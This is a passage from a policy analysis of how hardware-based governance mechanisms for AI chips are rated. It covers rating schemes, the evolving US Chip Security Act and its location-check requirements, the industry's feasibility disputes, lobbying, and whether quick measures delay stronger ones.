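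Attack trees can show this difference. These diagrams break an attack into steps and mark where the attacker must complete all of them and where any one is enough. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* proposes a quantitative tool based on attack trees as an alternative to risk matrices.

Rating each check separately also hides the effect of shared components. Suppose two checks each miss 30% of violations. If they fail independently, both will miss only 9%. But suppose both rely on the same signing key, which attackers copy in 20% of cases, defeating both checks, and each check otherwise fails independently 12.5% of the time. Each check still misses 30%, so its separate rating would be the same, but together they miss about 21%.

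*Multi-criteria analysis* describes a dispute over choosing a set of options. Analysts had ranked five possible sites for storing American nuclear waste, and the government announced that it would investigate those ranked first, third and fifth. Ralph Keeney, one of the analysts, then looked for the best combination of three, since investigating two very similar sites at once would be wasteful. Similarity between sites was therefore a legitimate reason to depart from the top three, but Keeney's new analysis still excluded the site ranked fifth. Opponents filed 46 lawsuits, and a congressional investigation supported the analysis but found the government's decision process flawed.

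*The Green Book 2026*, the British Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, recommends dividing a proposal into categories, rating the choices in each category red, amber or green, discarding the red ones, and combining the rest into complete options. For chip governance, the categories could include where to keep the signing key, how to seal the chip and who inspects it. Officials would then compare whole systems, including the order in which to introduce their parts. Ansari, for example, suggests starting with domestic rules that rely on existing measures, then adding enforcement between pairs of states, and finally treaty verification.

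### What a sound rating would publish

*The Green Book 2026* recommends against simple weighting and scoring, which it says lacks an objective basis and can reduce transparency. It allows a full analysis with swing weights if an expert guides it. But such an analysis takes time and requires participants who can agree on what they want, which is hard for rival states.

Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, also defends simple tables. He argues that a risk matrix can keep a workshop on track, make priorities more consistent and summarize complicated information. The discussion it prompts is sometimes more useful than the rating. Talbot accepts that matrices can mislead when the people using them are inexperienced, biased or pursuing an agenda.

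This defence works much better for a table of separate scores than for a single total. *Multi-criteria analysis* notes that consumer magazines often publish such tables because their readers have different priorities. Readers of a chip governance study also have different priorities, since they may include an export-control agency, a treaty negotiator and a chipmaker. However, the manual warns that readers tend to add up the scores in their heads, giving every criterion equal weight. For tables without weights, it therefore recommends descriptions, natural units or simple symbols instead of scores out of 100.

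A sound rating would start by specifying the policy goal, the attacker and the exact version of each mechanism. Where measurements exist, it would give them in their original units, such as dollars per chip, years to deployment and percentage of speed lost. Each judgement would have a range, a date and a short explanation. *The Green Book 2026* already asks officials to record the evidence, assumptions and sources behind every rating in a brief paragraph.

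Researchers who also want to publish a ranking should state any minimum requirements, who chose the weights and what difference in performance each weight represents. They should rate likely combinations of mechanisms as well as individual ones. They should also report the point at which the top-ranked mechanism changes, such as the weight of 5/14 in the worked example. Two readers who prefer weights of 0.2 and 0.3 for tamper resistance could then see that location verification ranks first under both.

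## Do the ratings influence which designs get promoted?

The clearest link between policy and assessment is the government's influence on what researchers assess. When the US Commerce Department tightened its export rules in October 2023, it asked for technical solutions that would stop buyers from combining controlled chips into clusters large enough to train dangerous AI models. The RAND paper *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues, 2024) was a response to this request and examined offline licensing and the fixed-set bandwidth limit. Both suited the request because they restrict what a buyer can do with a large number of chips.

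Congress later took up neither design. In 2024 CNAS advised the government to favour mechanisms that were "implementable immediately", such as location verification. The Chip Security Act followed in May 2025 and would have required location checks on exported chips, but only a study of other mechanisms. The House version, *Chip Security Act* (2025), from Representative Huizenga's office, would have given Commerce a year to work out which "additional mechanisms" to add.

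The bill's resemblance to the CNAS paper's earlier advice is weak evidence of influence, because lawmakers who had never read the paper could have got the same idea from news reports about smuggling. Better evidence would be a sponsor who credited the paper, or a draft that passed between CNAS researchers and congressional staff.

The published grades are an even less likely cause. Only two of the graded assessments appeared before the bill. Wasil and colleagues thought chip location tracking still needed research, and Scher and Thiergart rated it High but expected it to take two to four years. The bill originally set a deadline of 180 days. Its sponsors may have had in mind a simpler check than a system for enforcing a treaty on rival states, but neither study would have led them to such a short deadline. The bill kept advancing after Barnett and colleagues gave hardware-based location checks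 a Low grade in July 2025.

### The rating scheme inside the bill

The bill would create its own rating scheme. On 28 June, Huizenga offered a full version of the bill as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). Under that version, Commerce would carry out two assessments.

The first assessment is due within 210 days, when Commerce must recommend mechanisms that detect smuggling effectively, are technically feasible and cost-effective, and preserve American technological leadership. Within a year of the law's enactment, it must then require exported AI chips to have a mechanism that can show whether someone has diverted them, but only "to the extent consistent with" its own recommendations. An unfavourable assessment could therefore shrink the mandate, which is more legal force than any think tank's grade has had.

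A mechanism has to meet all of these conditions, as with the minimum thresholds in the last section. It also has to be ready by the day of enactment, because the mandate covers only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on that date. A guarantee processor would therefore not qualify, however well it resisted tampering.

The second assessment is due within two years, with annual updates for three more. It covers ways to prevent tampering and any other method Commerce considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use. The table compares the factors required in the assessment with the seven criteria used so far.

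| Factor in the June 2026 text | Nearest criterion | What Commerce would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility, reliability and effectiveness | Time to deployment, in part | What counts as feasible, and for which goal |
| Potential costs | Added cost | Whether to count exporters' costs, owners' costs or both |
| Effect on the chip's performance | Performance overhead | Which workloads to test |
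| New vulnerabilities | Tamper resistance, but against outsiders | Which outsiders to consider |
| Benefits for compliance, for detecting diversion and for companies' inventory management | None; this is effectiveness | How to measure smuggling that did not happen |
| Susceptibility to tampering | Tamper resistance | Which class of attacker to assume |
| Expected cost of circumvention at scale | Tamper resistance | How many chips count as "at scale" |

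The last factor, the cost of defeating a method on many chips, is the most useful because most published schemes grade readiness and leave the attacker's costs out of the grade. Commerce would have to estimate this cost, written as *F*/*N* + *m* in the discussion of tampering, and its estimate would mean little unless it gave the number of chips.

Privacy is not on the list of factors, but a separate clause requires Commerce to prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks. Retrofit and trust assumptions are both missing. Omitting trust assumptions is the more serious gap in a law about exports, since foreign buyers may refuse a chip because of who controls it. Commerce must assess foreign competitors' chips every year, and the text allows a waiver if the mechanisms burden American competitiveness too much. These provisions might eventually reveal a loss of trust, but only after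 buyers had switched to other suppliers.

The bill has no scale, weights or rule for combining the factors, so two successive secretaries of commerce could fill in the same table and reach opposite conclusions.

### What the bill no longer requires

The June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act is much looser than the May 2025 original. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the original with the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026. Most of the changes it describes are also in the June text.

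| Provision | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the basic requirement | 180 days | One year |
| Deadline for studying further mechanisms | One year | Two years |
| If the study finds a suitable mechanism | Commerce "shall" require it | Commerce "may" require it |
| What the study should help to stop | Unauthorised use, access or exploitation of chips | Illegal diversion of chips |
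| What Commerce must develop for useful additions | Requirements | Incentives |

The last two rows matter most for the stronger designs. A study of unauthorised *use* would naturally cover workload attestation and guarantee processors, which check what a chip computes, while a study of diversion need only establish where the chip went. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, a summary of the legislation, an earlier version of the bill required the study to examine workload verification. The June text does not mention workload verification, although Commerce could still include it under the clause on unauthorised use.

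The law grew out of proposals for on-chip mechanisms, but it could now take effect without putting anything new on a chip. For the basic requirement, Commerce can accept periodic audits at the customer's site, attestations from an American company that controls the chips and can account for all of them, or timed location checks.

Audits are ready to use, but that is little evidence that they work. *Pass the Chip Security Act*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, describes a prosecution in which the defendants allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to move labels between machines. Rehman objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections rather than random ones, which gives an owner time to prepare. The 95% chance of detection calculated earlier for a sample of 60 chips assumes that the owner cannot prepare.

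Under two of its clauses, the law would not direct Commerce to require mechanisms that hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or location checks that need physical changes to hardware. Off-switches, offline licensing and bandwidth limits restrict how a chip works, so they seem to fall under the first clause. The clauses do not forbid such mechanisms, but an official who wanted to require one would find little support in this law.

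### Is location checking feasible?

When the sponsors introduced the bill in May 2025, they said the necessary technology existed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, disagreed in March 2026 and called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia privately assured Representative Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, during technical discussions that it could comply, but never put this in writing.

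Both sides could be right, because "feasible" is ambiguous here, as it was in the rating schemes. Nvidia's engineers may have meant that they could write firmware to answer a timed signal. The association may have doubted that such a system would work reliably on every exported chip, even when owners tried to defeat it. Scher and Thiergart's High grade and Barnett and colleagues' Low grade differ in much the same way.

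The easier task, tracking the chips of cooperative owners, is now known to be feasible. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool became generally available at no charge in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling.

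The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* also argues that the necessary infrastructure and international coordination do not exist, and that chips would need more components, power and processing. The point about components is weak against the June text, which does not direct Commerce to require new hardware for location checks. The point about infrastructure is stronger, since somebody would have to build and run the servers that time the replies.

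Companies have financial interests on both sides. NBC News reported in June 2026 that firms selling location technology supported the bill. A mandate would bring them customers, so their support is poor evidence that the method works against smugglers. Their products do show that at least part of it exists.

The most careful independent assessment, *Tracking AI Chips*, was not published until September 2026. It comes from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and rates ways of locating chips on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It recommends timed signals backed by physical inspections as more robust than video inspections or inventory software. It predicts that the cost will be "feasible but non-trivial", and that the main benefits will be leads for investigators and higher costs for smugglers. But it warns that the method has significant shortcomings that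 have received too little attention.

CSET recommends letting companies choose their own methods at first, after which Commerce could mandate the best ones or stay flexible. The June text takes much the same approach but came three months before CSET's report, so the similarity between the recommendation and the eventual law doesn't show that CSET shaped the law.

### The December defence package

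The Chip Security Act will probably become law as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) records that the House passed its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. Eight days earlier, a vote to open debate on the Senate's version had failed, with 50 in favour and 46 against. *Tech* (2026), an article reposted by Senator Banks's office, cited several sources who expected the Senate's version to include the Chip Security Act and two other chip measures.

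On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip bills for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to attach all three bills to the defense bill.

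The text of the package was still unpublished on 4 December. Faisal writes that the act would direct Commerce to require "location tracking or inventory monitoring" for advanced chips shipped abroad. That wording fits the flexible June version better than the original mandate, but it does not show whether negotiators kept the assessment factors or deadlines.

If the June deadlines have survived and the law takes effect at the end of 2026, the basic requirement would apply by the end of 2027. The second assessment would follow by the end of 2028, and Commerce could take until the end of 2030 to require anything stronger.

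### Smuggling, fit and lobbying

Supporters of the bill mostly talk about smuggling. ANI's *US panel advances chip security act to curb smuggling of AI semiconductors* (2026) reports a House committee's statement that the bill responded to concerns in its report on DeepSeek, which concluded that the Chinese company had used advanced Nvidia chips. A week before the March vote, prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, and Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the indictment gave the effort new urgency. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), chairman Brian Mast also cites repeated espionage, theft and diversion.

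The people who promoted the bill gave smuggling as their reason, which is much better evidence of their motive than the bill's resemblance to CNAS's advice. Smuggling explains why Congress acted but not why it chose location checks, because offline licensing would also hurt smugglers, who could not renew a stolen chip's licence.

Location checks are promoted partly because they give export officials exactly the information they want. The change in favoured designs since 2023 supports this explanation. Researchers offered licensing and bandwidth limits when Commerce asked how to prevent large clusters. Location checks became the favourite when Congress asked how to find diverted chips, although the relative maturity of the designs had changed little in between.

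The fit is imperfect, however. At the December hearing, Scott complained about Chinese developers who use advanced chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Those chips may be where their export licences require, in which case a location check would find nothing wrong. Congress is dealing with remote access through a separate bill in the same package.

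Lobbying may explain what the bill leaves out. If lawmakers had cared only about readiness and stopping smugglers, firmware licensing for chips that had not yet shipped would have been a serious candidate. But the June text avoids anything that hinders a chip, and "kill switch" is the phrase Nvidia used when it denied having back doors during the H20 dispute. Again, this resemblance does not prove that lobbying shaped the bill, since lawmakers may have had their own reasons to avoid a feature that might disable an ally's data centre.

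Rehman assumes that industry pressure, mainly from the Semiconductor Industry Association, lengthened the deadlines. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up draft dated 15 July, already appears to replace unauthorised use with diversion and requirements with incentives. A version from 29 August, also posted by the House Rules Committee (2025), gives Commerce two years for the study. The association's public attack came at least six months later, so it cannot have caused these changes, though private lobbying might have.

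Nvidia lobbied on chip exports. At the December hearing, Senator Jim Banks said the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the Gain AI Act, which Nvidia kept out of the previous defence bill with White House support. This is evidence that Nvidia can influence chip legislation, but it doesn't show whether the company affected the Chip Security Act.

Political pressure also seems to explain Nvidia's conduct better than any rating does. The company made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers the day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face Congress. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes the stated aim as combating "possible smuggling and diversion". According to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bloomberg's reporters saw a shift by the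 company, which had opposed tighter controls in the past.

Lawmakers probably ruled out designs that weren't ready. They wanted to catch smugglers and looked for something that already worked, which excluded the guarantee processor and the off-switch before anyone had to compare their merits. CNAS's advice may have helped persuade them to require readiness. The formal grades, on a four-step scale, probably added very little, since lawmakers could see without them that no off-switch was for sale.

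### What research funders asked for

Readiness affects research funding differently, because a design's immaturity is a reason to fund research on it. In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic grantmaker, ran a grant round specifically for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, the family of designs that includes the guarantee processor. Almost every other design had a higher readiness grade.

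The round came too early to have been based on the grades from Barnett and colleagues or from Ansari. It also specified a design instead of stating a problem and letting any design compete for the money. Such a call can bias later reviews, because the funded design gets detailed reports, cost estimates and prototypes, which give reviewers more evidence for it than for designs that nobody paid to develop. Ansari graded mechanisms by their most advanced publicly documented state, so funding could raise a design's grade even if an unfunded rival were just as practical.

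Later assessments do recommend what to fund. Ansari lists research priorities, and IFP set a target on the TRL scale for the programme it wants the government to fund. If an agency issued a call for proposals with those priorities or that target, that would be much clearer evidence of influence than anything in the history of the Chip Security Act.

### Does the quick option delay the stronger ones?

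Choosing the quickest mechanism could hold back stronger ones. Once a software check satisfies the law, a chipmaker has little commercial reason to pay for tamper-resistant hardware, and lawmakers may feel they have dealt with the problem. The June text adds to this risk because it offers only incentives for improvements and lets Commerce decide whether to ever require them.

If chipmakers waited for the second assessment at the end of 2028 before starting serious work, they would finish between mid-2034 and the end of 2036, based on the earlier estimate of 5.5 to 8 years. Even the fastest schedule would miss the earlier of Ansari's two dates for the loss of control over chip manufacturing, and the slowest would barely meet the later one, around 2036.

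Ratings can also reinforce themselves. If officials adopt a mechanism because it is rated mature, it gains users, engineers and test results, which make it more mature. Because of Fleet Intelligence, a new survey would probably rate software location tracking higher than Ansari did in April and give the off-switch the same rating as before, since nobody has tried to build it. A policymaker who read only the two surveys could mistake the results of earlier choices for evidence about which design is better.

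The opposite argument is that simple mechanisms help prepare for stronger ones. Location checks need protected signing keys, secure firmware and officials who can investigate suspicious results, and licensing would need all of these too. Engineers could use regular estimates of what it costs to cheat to decide which defences to improve first. The bill also allows but does not require Commerce to keep a record of where every exported chip is and who uses it, which Rehman thinks would later help to verify a treaty.

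Foster's plans offer some support for this view. Foster told MIT Technology Review of plans to introduce stricter legislation in the new year, under which an advanced chip would need a licence to operate and the licence would have to be verified before the chip could connect. At least one sponsor therefore treats location checks as a first step. The proposal would still face an industry that objected to much weaker requirements.

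Which of these views is right depends partly on which option Commerce picks. If it requires timed checks, millions of chips could end up with better-protected keys and a network of servers to connect to, and a later law could build on both. If it accepts periodic audits and company attestations, exporters could comply for years without making any chip more secure, which would leave the stronger designs no closer to use than they are today.
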